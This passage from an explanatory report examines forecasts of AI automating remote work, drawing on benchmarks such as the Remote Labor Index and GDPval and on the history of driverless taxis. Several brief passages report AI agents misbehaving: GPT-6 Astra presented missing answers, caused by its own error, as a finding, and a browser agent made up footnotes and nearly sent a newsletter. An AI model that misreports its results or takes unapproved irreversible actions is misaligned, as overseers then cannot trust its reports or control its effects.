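# Forecasting the speed of remote-work automation, and what self-driving cars can teach about it

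## The question and the terms it needs

Remote-work automation means AI systems taking over jobs that people do entirely at a computer, such as software engineering, bookkeeping, translation and much of customer service. In 2025 and 2026, AI systems went from completing almost no paid remote projects unaided to completing a small but growing share of them. Some forecasters expect AI to take over nearly all remote work within a few years, while others expect this to take several decades. Many of them argue from the history of self-driving cars, which seemed nearly finished long before they carried passengers without a driver.

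Forecasters disagree about when remote work will be automated, partly because they disagree about AI and partly because they mean different things by "automated." Two people can agree on every fact about current systems and still give dates twenty years apart, because one means the year AI could do an accountant's work and the other means the year firms stop employing accountants.

### Remote jobs

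A remote job is one that a person can do entirely through a computer, without being physically present. It does not matter where the person actually works. A payroll clerk who commutes to an office and spends the day in a spreadsheet has a remote job.

Estimates of how many jobs qualify vary by a factor of about three. In Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work*, the language model GPT-4o labelled every task in O*NET, an occupation database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. It classed 34% of tasks as remote, but only 13% of occupations had all five of their most important tasks classed that way, and 18% had all of their top three. The economists Dingel and Neiman had earlier found that people could do 37% of US jobs, accounting for 46% of wages, entirely from home. Epoch AI suggests that the two counts differ because they had different purposes. Dingel and Neiman wanted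 to know what work could continue during a pandemic, when a doctor's video call was an acceptable substitute for a visit.

The share of people who actually work fully remotely is lower still. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *People at work by telework status*, 10.5% of Americans at work in 2025 teleworked for all their hours and another 11.9% for some of them. Barrero, Bloom and Davis (2026), in *All Full-Time Wage and Salary Workers*, put the fully remote share of full-time employees at 11% in May 2026. For a forecast about AI, the strict count of 13% to 18% is probably the best starting point, since software cannot do a job's physical tasks, even if there is only one. But that count is a share of occupations, which may differ from the share of workers. A reasonable upper figure is 37% of jobs.

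It is not always clear whether a job counts as remote work. Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, gives the example of event planners, who can do most of their work over video calls but do it worse if they can never walk through a venue or get to know a supplier in person. A forecaster can include or exclude such jobs, as long as they decide before making the forecast.

### Four finish lines

Work is automatable when AI could do it at acceptable quality and cost, whether or not anyone uses AI that way. It is automated when AI does it and no person does. Much current use of AI is instead assistance, in which AI does part of the work while a person directs it, checks it and is responsible for the result.

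Forecasts tend to conflate four events: all the tasks in a job become automatable, the job as a whole becomes automatable, employers automate it, and people no longer hold it. These could happen at very different times, as bookkeeping shows. A bookkeeper enters invoices, matches payments to them, reconciles the ledger with the bank statement, chases missing receipts and decides where an odd expense belongs. Suppose that by 2028 (an invented date) AI can do each of these tasks well enough when given the right documents and a clear instruction. It still couldn't do the whole job, because much of the job is noticing that a document is missing and knowing who has it.

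Toner describes a Georgetown University colleague who does similar work, managing a research centre's finances through several clumsy university portals with partly outdated guidance. The colleague has to know who can approve an exception and stay on good terms with that person. None of this takes exceptional intellect, but very little of it exists in a form that anyone could paste into an AI model. If AI could handle that side of bookkeeping too by 2031, employers would still have to buy the systems, redesign their controls and satisfy their auditors, and many small firms would leave a working arrangement alone until the bookkeeper retired. Employers might finish the switch in 2037.

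Employment could lag behind even that, if former bookkeepers stay on as advisers under the old title. It could also fall much sooner. If a bookkeeper who used to handle 20 clients can handle 50 with AI assistance, a town with 1,000 client firms needs 20 bookkeepers instead of 50. The town loses 60% of its bookkeeping positions even though AI has not taken over any whole job. Cheaper bookkeeping might bring in new clients, which would make the loss smaller. Economists seem to expect some movement of this kind. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026) reports that they ranked clerical workers near the bottom for expected employment change through 2030. Employment figures are therefore poor evidence of whether AI can do a job.

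The share of tasks AI can do may differ greatly from the share of jobs it can do in full. If AI could do 90% of all tasks, and the other 10% fell at random across jobs of ten tasks each, it could do every task in only 35% of jobs (0.9 to the tenth power). Real tasks cluster by type within jobs, which raises the share of jobs that are fully covered. With 34% of tasks remote, random scattering would leave under 1% of occupations with five remote tasks out of five, but Epoch AI found 13%. Estimates also depend on whether they count wages or workers. Bouquet (2026) finds that the tasks exposed to software built on language models account for about 52% of the wage bill but only 42% of employment.

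Survey forecasts depend heavily on which event the question describes. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, asks some of them when AI will be able to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both questions concern what can be automated, including physical work. In the latest round, which 1,580 researchers answered in December 2024, respondents gave a 50% chance of reaching this point by 2042 for tasks and by 2098 for occupations, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. In the 2023 round the gap was more than 69 years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so it is hard to read these gaps as considered forecasts of a delay between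 the two. AI Impacts says the reason is unclear, but differences in definition and wording may account for part of it.

In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked respondents a narrower question, which was how much of their own current work AI will be able to do by 2030. Over half of the staff of Anthropic, the AI company that published the survey, expect it to be able to do at least 80%, compared with 5% of US workers. An answer of 80% still leaves a fifth of the job that AI couldn't do, and the question doesn't cover whether any employer will use AI for the rest.

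### The shape of the transition

Forecasters often draw the spread of a technology as an S-shaped curve, slow at first, fastest in the middle and slow again as the share nears its ceiling. The usual formula is the logistic one:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

S(t) is the share of work automated (or automatable) in year t, m is the year in which the share reaches 50%, and k sets the steepness. Under this formula, the odds, S/(1 − S), grow by the same factor every year. They are 1 to 9 at a share of 10% and 9 to 1 at 90%, an 81-fold increase. The transition length, the time the share takes to rise from 10% to 90%, is therefore ln(81)/k years, or about 4.4/k.

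That result doesn't depend on the midpoint m, so a forecaster can be right about when the change starts and badly wrong about how long it takes to go from 10% to 90%. The three curves below all reach 10% in 2028.

| Years from 10% to 90% | k (per year) | Years from 1% to 10% | Year of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.88 | 2.7 | 2033 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 5.5 | 2038 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 10.9 | 2048 |

Early data are only of limited help in estimating k. If the automated share went from 2% to 4% in a year, k would be about 0.71 and the transition would take a little over six years. But the same two points fit a curve that levels off at 50% and never reaches 90%. The basic formula assumes that the curve levels off at 100% and that its end mirrors its start. Both assumptions concern the work that is hardest to automate, about which early data provide little information.

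Two further terms describe the growth of AI ability. The time horizon, which the evaluation organisation METR tracks, is the length of task that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, however long the system takes, so a system with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The doubling time is how long a measured quantity, such as the time horizon, takes to double. With a doubling time of six months, a two-hour horizon would grow to 32 hours in two years.

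### Levels of driving automation

Driving has had a standard vocabulary for partial automation since 2014. The current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering association SAE International, sorts driving features into six levels. A feature's level depends on who steers and controls the speed, who watches the road, who takes over when something fails, and whether the feature works only under certain conditions, such as on a motorway or within one district. The office column below applies the same criteria to office work by analogy.

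| Level | On the road | In bookkeeping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A person does all the driving, perhaps with warnings or emergency braking | A person keeps the books; software flags totals that do not balance |
| 1, driver assistance | The car steers or controls its speed, but not both | AI reads the invoices; the bookkeeper does the rest |
| 2, supervised self-driving | The car does both; the driver watches throughout | AI drafts the month's books; the bookkeeper checks every entry |
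| 3, conditional | The car drives in limited conditions; a person must take over on request | AI posts routine entries unchecked; a bookkeeper on call must step in on request |
| 4, driverless within a limited area | The car drives and, if something fails, brings itself to a safe stop | AI keeps the books for one type of client and holds back any entry it cannot settle |
| 5, driverless anywhere | The same, wherever a human driver could manage | AI keeps any books that a human bookkeeper could |

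Level 4 is where fully unattended work begins: AI does the work from start to finish, and nobody checks each result before using it.

The levels describe roles, but they are easy to misread as grades for skill. According to *Driving Automation Definitions*, anyone who is expected to pay attention is still driving. This is true "even if your feet are off the pedals", according to SAE International's one-page chart for the public, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021). A driver who looks at a phone instead of the road is still the driver, but is neglecting the job. By the same reasoning, a bookkeeper who approves AI entries without reading them has not moved up to Level 4, because the AI is still only assisting and the bookkeeper is still expected to check its work.

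A "driverless" car may still depend on people. SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) explains that the 2021 revision introduced terms for remote support. A Level 4 car may rely on remote assistance, in which a person at a distance helps when the car's software cannot determine what to do. The office equivalent would be someone in a service centre who handles occasional problem invoices for hundreds of clients. A forecaster has to decide how much of this help to allow before the work no longer counts as automated.

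Self-driving cars became the usual comparison because impressive demonstrations came long before driverless service. To a passenger, a good Level 2 ride and a Level 4 ride can look identical, with nobody touching the wheel as the car crosses town. They differ in whether the driver or the car must handle the rare failure, and an hour on a route the company picked reveals almost nothing about whether the car can. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, ran cars on public roads with a person behind the wheel for about a decade before it opened a driverless service to the public. An AI agent that completes an office project in a demonstration may be at the same early stage. It may also be closer to unsupervised use than the comparison suggests, because office errors such as a wrong ledger entry are rarely fatal and a colleague can often correct them later.

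### The forecaster's checklist

A forecast of remote-work automation has a definite meaning once it specifies six things. A question in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* specifies all six. The institute asked a panel of experts about "artificial general intelligence", which it defined by performance at non-physical work.

| Item | What the forecast must state | The institute's question |
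|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Which jobs or tasks, and whether the count is by heads, hours or wages | Every primarily non-physical occupation |
| Threshold | What share of that work | At least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation |
| Quality bar | As good as whom | Better than a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 |
| Cost limit | How expensive the AI may be | At most five times the cost of equivalent human labour |
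| Automatable or automated | Ability or actual use | Ability, in a commercially available system |
| Date | By when, with what probability | 80% before 2100; if so, median year 2050 |

Small changes to an entry can change the answer a lot. Few employers would pay five times a bookkeeper's wage for bookkeeping, so a system could pass this test without making the job automatable in the sense used above. The quality bar, by contrast, is too strict, since most firms manage with bookkeepers below the 90th percentile. Three forecasters who debated the subject in 2023 set the threshold at 99% of fully remote jobs. On a logistic curve, going from 90% to 99% takes more than half as long as going from 10% to 90%.

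The median date of 2050 assumes that the event happens before 2100. The median expert gives that an 80% chance, so the implied chance by 2050 is nearer 40% than 50%. This is only approximate because the two figures are medians of separate answers. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends stating two points of the distribution instead of a single year. It summarises an earlier round of the researcher survey as a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103.

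## Measuring how much remote work AI can do now

A forecast of the transition has to start from the share of remote work that AI can do now. If that share follows a logistic curve that takes ten years to go from 10% to 90%, it takes about four and a half years to rise from 2.5% to 16%, so mistaking one of those values for the other would shift the whole forecast by that long. Researchers' measurements for the best AI systems of 2026 range from almost nothing to about three quarters, mostly because they tested different kinds of work and defined success differently.

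### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index comes closest to measuring paid remote work directly. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI, published this set of 240 freelance projects in October 2025. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. They dropped 21 categories that did not suit a standard test, such as local photography, which is physical work, and search-engine optimisation, where results take time to appear. They advertised in the other 43 categories, recruited 358 freelancers and collected 550 finished projects, paying $41 on average for each. They removed projects that required contact with other people or whose files judges could not view in a web browser, and added some work from outside Upwork.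 The final set covers 23 of Upwork's categories.

The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are much higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects took over 100 hours or cost over $10,000. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, describes some of the ten public projects. One client wanted a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of its features, all made from photographs, which took the freelancer 60 hours. Another wanted an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for a particular list of instruments, which took 30 hours.

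An AI agent, meaning a language model that can use tools and work through many steps on its own, receives the brief, the input files and a list of file formats the judges can open. It can't ask the client questions or show anyone a first draft. When it finishes, a trained human judge reads the brief, compares the AI's files with the professional's, and gives a grade from 1 to 3 with a written reason. A 1 means a reasonable client would reject the AI's version. A 2 means the client would accept it and it meets the brief as well as the professional's version, and a 3 means it is also better overall. The automation rate is the share of projects graded 2 or 3.

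Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists. They found that a deliverable, particularly in design, could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards, so they asked judges for an overall judgement instead. They report that judges agreed with each other more than 94% of the time. High agreement is weaker evidence of reliability when judges fail nearly every project. Two judges who each passed a random 3% of projects, for example, would also agree about 94% of the time.

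### From 2.5% to 15.8%

When the Index came out, the best agent passed 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. The percentages all correspond to whole numbers of projects out of 240, so the sampling error is easy to calculate.

| AI system | Results published | Automation rate | Projects passed | 95% interval |
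|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent at release | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 | 1.2% to 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | by February 2026 | 4.2% | 10 | 2.3% to 7.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 | 3.8% to 10.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 | 5.5% to 12.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 | 11.8% to 21.0% |

The standard error of a share p measured on n projects is √(p(1 − p)/n). It is 1.0 percentage point for 6 passes out of 240 and 2.4 points for 38 passes. The intervals in the table come from the Wilson formula, which works better than "plus or minus two standard errors" when there are only a few passes. They are calculated as if the 240 projects were a random sample from a larger pool of similar work, and they don't include any error by the judges.

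Luck in which projects were chosen therefore can't explain the rise from 2.5% to 15.8%. The size of the rise is much less certain. The score grew 6.3-fold, but the 2.5% is based on only 6 passes, so the data are compatible with anything from about a 3-fold to a 15-fold rise. The true range is probably a little narrower, since both agents attempted the same projects. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is about two and a half standard errors, so it is probably real, but the gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could easily be luck.

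Some news coverage put Fable 5's score at 16.1%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, judges had assessed only 218 of the 240 projects before restrictions on access to the model took effect, and the score would fall to 14.6% if the other 22 all failed. Both scores fit 35 passes, out of 218 and 240 projects respectively. A score of 15.8% fits 38 passes out of 240, so the judges probably assessed those 22 later and passed three.

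The 15.8% appears to be the latest published score on the Index. It predates Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and 5.2, as well as GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

### What else changed between the scores

The evaluators also gave the AI agents more time and better tools. In the first round, according to Brand and Burnham, agents had one hour per project and computers with little of the relevant software. By July 2026, an agent had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor if the project needed one, and a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs. It could operate the desktop by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. It could spend up to $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per unit of text.

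The Center for AI Safety also added what it calls a worker-critic loop. Agents tend to overrate their own work, so a second agent opens the files in each deliverable and checks them against the brief, as a demanding client would. The first agent then revises until the critic approves the work or the budget runs out. The Center found that this improved results but did not publish by how much.

The July results include no older model under the new conditions, so the rise can't be divided exactly between better models and better conditions. Limited evidence from two comparisons suggests that better models probably account for most of it. Claude Opus 4.5 already had more time and more software than the first agents and still scored only about 4%, so those two changes alone can't have done much. In July, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 worked under nearly the same conditions, apart from the budget, yet Fable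 5 passed almost twice as many projects.

The better conditions are no reason to discount the score as a measure of what AI can do today, because an employer would also give an AI system decent software and more than an hour. They matter more for estimating the growth rate, because evaluators can lift a one-hour limit only once, and a trend line that includes the resulting gain will be too steep.

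The budgets also help show whether AI can do the work at an acceptable cost. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 on every project, the 240 attempts would have cost $36,000 and produced 38 acceptable deliverables, or about $950 per acceptable deliverable. Professionals charged $633 on average. The real figure for Fable 5 is lower because most attempts finished under the cap, and AI prices tend to fall. But the calculation leaves out the cost of having somebody find the 38 good deliverables among the 202 bad ones.

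### Why people still do the judging

Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, an AI agent that opens both deliverables in the proper programs and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers adjusted the judge's strictness on four earlier systems until its overall pass rate matched the human judges' rate of 3.3%, then used it to evaluate two new models.

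| Model | Human judges | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The automated judge overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold and Opus 4.8's more than twofold. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could be used to compare them. But anyone using it to measure the success rate itself would have concluded that AI could do almost a fifth of the projects when no model could yet do close to that many.

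The Center's explanation is that judging such a project takes the same skills as doing it. One project required a floor plan and photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A judge had to open the 3D file to notice, and AI agents are still poor at operating the software needed to do that. If this explanation is right, the overestimate could recur with each new generation of models, as their work looks more and more finished.

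### GDPval and APEX-Agents

Two other tests cover more conventional office work, and AI does far better on them. For GDPval, OpenAI had experts write 30 tasks for each of 44 occupations, 1,320 in all. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer must prepare a quote for a prospective client from a price list, following international health standards. Human experts compare the AI's output with a professional's, much as on the Remote Labor Index. Brand and Burnham report that in February 2026, experts preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's output in 60% of comparisons and called 14% a tie, for a combined 74%. The best score on the Index at the time was 4%.

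*APEX-Agents* (2026) tests agents in 33 simulated workplaces built by Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to train and test AI. The 480 tasks come from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. In a typical task, the agent has to decide whether the data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under European law, and to find the relevant documents among files about other clients and other legal systems.

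| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Mostly real freelance projects | Written by experts | Written by experts, then made harder |
| Typical output | Video, 3D models, design, audio | Documents and spreadsheets | A written answer |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Information supplied | Only what the task needs | Only what the task needs | Much more than the task needs |
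| Who judges | People, against a professional's work | People, against a professional's work | AI, against a list of required facts |
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% | 30% |

Scores on APEX-Agents have since risen steeply. By late September 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led the leaderboard on Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* with 75.5%, plus or minus 4.7 points. Mercor has revised the tasks since the earlier score of 30%, so the two scores may not be directly comparable. APEX-Agents also uses an AI judge, but inflated scores are probably less of a problem here than on the Index, because checking a written answer for specific facts is much easier than inspecting a 3D model.

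OpenAI now uses GDPval v2, an internal successor to GDPval with longer assignments. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports the company's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra. That difference is of little use for setting a starting value without the scores themselves.

Brand and Burnham argue that even a perfect score on all three tests would not show that AI can take over a profession. In each test, the agent receives one complete set of instructions, works alone and hands in its result. Employees usually have to find out what a client or manager really wants, get comments on a draft, and account for company policies that the request doesn't mention. Brand and Burnham therefore expect high scores to change jobs as coding agents have changed programming, with people spending less time doing tasks and more time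 planning, delegating and checking.

The argument is strong for salaried jobs, as Toner's example of the research centre's finances illustrates. It is weaker for freelance work, as Brand and Burnham partly concede, because a client who hires a stranger for a one-off project has to put most of the context in the brief anyway. But Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required human interaction, so even for freelance work the Index covers only the more self-contained projects.

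### Epoch AI's trials on its own work

Epoch AI tried to get around this problem by testing AI on its own employees' tasks. For *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), the researcher Anson Ho picked three tasks that he or his colleagues had done, spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get an AI system to do each one, and concluded that he wouldn't use any of the results.

The first task was to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than forty parameters. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, produced a working site, but its predictions differed widely from the real model's. For the second task, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article from data Ho supplied. After two rounds of feedback, with about forty comments, Ho still thought it would be easier to start from scratch. The third and most routine task was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch AI's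 website and newsletter, which takes a person about two hours. OpenAI's browser agent transferred the main text to the newsletter, then made up the footnotes, and at one point held its cursor over the button that would have sent the result to more than ten thousand subscribers.

Ho put the chance that AI would be able to do each task by the end of 2026 at 5% or 10%. He gave it even odds of managing the website by late 2027, the copying by mid-2028 and the article by around the start of 2029. He didn't expect to lose his job once AI could do all three, because he would move on to whatever it still couldn't do. He had also chosen tasks he thought would be relatively hard for AI, so the fact that it failed at all three doesn't imply that it would have failed at everything he does.

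Epoch AI later turned the exercise into a regular evaluation with five categories of work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports the results from October. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest among six models, meeting an average of 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to a model.

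That does not mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the work, because the requirements it misses may be the hard ones. Hong and colleagues describe a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to test other AI models. It set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer, and then reported the missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do. An employer who received that report would have to notice the mistake and have somebody repeat the experiment. Hong and colleagues say that the work on every task in the evaluation would have been rejected or sent back for revision if an employee had handed it in.

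Other office work shows a similar gap between partial and complete success. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a test of 91 tasks. Claude Fable 5 came first but fully solved only 3% of them. On 60 of the tasks, at least one model scored above 50%. Weaker models missed files or produced unusable results. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several sources, and a reviewer takes longer to notice those omissions.

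Epoch AI has partly automated one task, making basic charts, and removed it from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 can produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt most of the time. This is sensible for an employer, but forecasters should account for it when reading the results. If evaluators remove each task once AI can do it, the average score on the remaining tasks may stay low while AI takes over more of the work.

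The most recent tests, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026), cover models from the autumn of 2026. Hong tried Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard for an employee. Yet Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra top the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one score. Epoch AI is one small research organisation, so these trials can't give a rate for remote work in general, but they are good evidence that a model can lead on standard tests and still produce work that needs correcting.

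### Sixty thousand evaluations by workers

The broadest measurement comes from FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on more than 6,000 tasks from the O*NET database that involve text and that a model could plausibly help with. Experienced workers made more than 60,000 evaluations of the models' output.

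Mertens and colleagues studied whether AI improves in "crashing waves", jumping suddenly on a narrow group of tasks, or in "rising tides", improving gradually on most tasks at once. In the July 2026 version of the study, they found mainly rising tides. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If this pattern holds, forecasters have better grounds for extending a smooth trend, at least for tasks like those in the study, and workers should get more warning.

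If recent trends continue, Mertens and colleagues expect AI to complete most text-based tasks at minimally sufficient quality with a success rate of 88% to 97% by 2030. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. The rise in the success rate from 60% to 70% over five quarters increased the odds of success from 1.5 to 2.3, a factor of about 1.56. At the same pace, the odds would reach roughly 11 to 1 by the start of 2030, a success rate of about 92%. The projection therefore doesn't require progress to speed up, but it does assume that the remaining failures will be as easy to eliminate as the earlier ones. A task that a model still fails in 2029 may well be harder than one it learned to do in 2025.

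### Why text tasks score above 70% and whole projects near 16%

The 70% figure for the tasks from O*NET comes from 2025 models, while the 16% figure for the Index comes from a 2026 model. The gap between the two figures therefore understates how much worse AI does on the Index.

Different standards of quality must explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it. A minimally sufficient answer is one that a worker could use, while work passes on the Index only if it satisfies the brief as well as a professional's version does. But GDPval also compares AI with professionals, and GPT-5.2 Pro matched or beat them in 74% of cases. Projects on the Index also take many times longer than an hour and a half, but this may not explain much of the gap, because the Center for AI Safety found that AI fails no more often on the Index's long projects than on its short ones.

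The form of the work seems to matter more. Tasks in the FutureTech study involve text, which language models are built to handle. A project on the Index may call for a floor plan, a 3D model and a set of matching pictures, all made in graphical software that AI agents still operate badly. One defective file is enough to fail the project. The Center for AI Safety found that Fable 5's version of an engagement ring was much better than earlier AI models' versions, but its prongs were carelessly rounded, which a jeweller's client would not accept. Task selection adds to the difference, because Mertens and colleagues started with tasks that suit a language model, while Mazeika and colleagues started with whatever freelancers had sold.

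If this is right, the Index is a poor guide to some remote jobs. Bookkeepers and customer service agents don't make 3D models, so progress in graphical software could push the Index up quickly without bringing their jobs any closer to automation. AI might also already do much more than 16% of a bookkeeper's tasks. But Epoch AI's trials included plenty of writing, coding and data analysis, and the AI models still didn't meet the standard on those tasks, apparently because they called for judgement and knowledge of how Epoch AI likes things done, which better software skills would not provide.

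The starting value therefore depends on which endpoint the forecaster has chosen. For self-contained freelance projects, it is about 16% as of July 2026, and probably higher by the end of the year, given the newer models. For short text tasks judged by a minimal standard, it is above 70%. None of these studies tested a whole job. But the best models still can't complete most of the individual tasks in Epoch AI's trials without correction, so the share of remote jobs that AI could take over entirely in late 2026 is probably close to zero.

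## What happened in self-driving and how the forecasts fared

AI already does one kind of paid work unattended. In 15 American cities, passengers can hail a driverless taxi. This took between ten and forty years, depending on which events count as the start and finish, and driverless cars still cover less than one in every ten thousand miles driven in the United States. Many people made forecasts with specific dates, so the history also shows how accurately informed observers predicted the speed of automation.

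### From an empty autobahn to a public service

In his 2019 essay *AGI Has Been Delayed*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks recalls being present in 1987 when the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns announced that his vehicle had driven itself along an autobahn near Munich at 90 km/h. The table covers the field from that announcement to the first driverless service open to the public. The last column matters as much as the middle one, because "a car drove itself" can describe one van on an empty road or a fleet in city traffic.

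| Date | What happened | Scale and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Dickmanns's van drives itself on an autobahn | One van with a crew aboard, on a road without other traffic |
| 1995 | Navlab 5, a minivan from Carnegie Mellon University, steers itself from Pittsburgh to San Diego | 98.2% of 2,849 miles; two researchers worked the pedals and steered the rest |
| March 2004 | DARPA, the US military's research agency, holds a desert race for vehicles with nobody aboard | 15 finalists, no finishers; the best covered about 7 miles of 142 |
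| October 2005 | DARPA repeats the race | 5 of 23 finalists complete 132 miles |
| November 2007 | DARPA holds a race in staged city traffic | 6 of 11 finalists complete about 60 miles on a closed air base |
| 2009–2010 | Google starts its project and completes ten chosen routes of 100 miles each | Public roads, with a trained driver in every car |
| October 2015 | A blind man, Steve Mahan, rides alone through Austin in a Google prototype | One passenger on a short trip |
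| October 2020 | Waymo opens driverless rides to the public near Phoenix | About 50 square miles of wide suburban streets |

In 1995, Navlab 5 steered itself for about 98% of a 2,849-mile trip. A person had to steer for only about 51 miles, but the researchers couldn't know in advance which miles those would be, so one of them had to watch the road the whole way. A car that needs help at unpredictable moments saves no labour until it can detect those moments itself and wait safely.

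The vehicles in the DARPA races had no one inside, but the races left out most of what makes ordinary traffic difficult. The desert courses had no pedestrians or oncoming cars. Google hired several of the leading engineers from the races and began testing on public roads with a driver behind the wheel. Within a few years its demonstrations were very good. Andrej Karpathy, who later led the development of Tesla's self-driving software, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that he had taken a perfect ride around Palo Alto in one of Google's cars in about 2014. The public could not ride in a car without a driver until 2020, and then only in part of one metropolitan area.

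### Waymo since 2020

Waymo expanded slowly at first and then very quickly. It has offered driverless rides in San Francisco since 2022 and in Los Angeles since 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, citing TechCrunch, reports about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 in early 2026. If Waymo passed 500,000 in March 2026, ridership grew tenfold in 22 months, doubling every 6.6 months. Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025. Its all-time total by February 2026 was just over 20 million, according to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026), so about three quarters of its rides took place in 2025.

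The number of cities rose just as suddenly. WLRN's *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets* (2026) reports that Waymo went from six metropolitan areas to ten in one day in February 2026, although only invited customers could ride in the new four. It had reached 15 by early November. Its fleet is still small. Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November.

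The most detailed figures come from California, where Waymo must report its operations to the state's Public Utilities Commission. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses the data for the third quarter of 2026.

| California, July to September 2026 | Figure | Previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Rides | 4.08 million | 3% more |
| Miles driven | 33.3 million | 15% fewer |
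| Share of miles with no rider aboard | 47.9% | 41.1% |
| Remote-assistance stops per 1,000 miles | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Collisions, including the most minor | 201 | 291 |

September was Waymo's busiest month in the state, with about 357,000 rides a week, 50% more than a year earlier. That is rapid growth for a transport company, but at that rate ridership takes about 20 months to double, roughly three times as long as it did nationally from 2024 to early 2026. Part of the slowdown may be temporary, since ridership was low in July and August while Waymo's cars were off the freeways.

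The cars had no passengers for almost half the miles they drove. Some empty driving is unavoidable, because a taxi has to reach its next passenger, but the share of empty miles had been falling as the service matured. Hubbard suggests several possible reasons for the reversal, including a fleet that grew faster than demand and cars preparing for new areas. Over the quarter, miles driven rose 18% while rides fell 3%, so forecasters could reach opposite conclusions about progress depending on which they measured.

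### How much help the cars still get

Waymo's cars stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times during the quarter, or about 4 times per 100 rides. Passengers probably experience fewer stops, because the cars need help at a fairly constant rate per mile and drive some of those miles without a rider. If the rate is the same with and without a rider, only about half the stops happen during rides, or about 2 per 100 rides.

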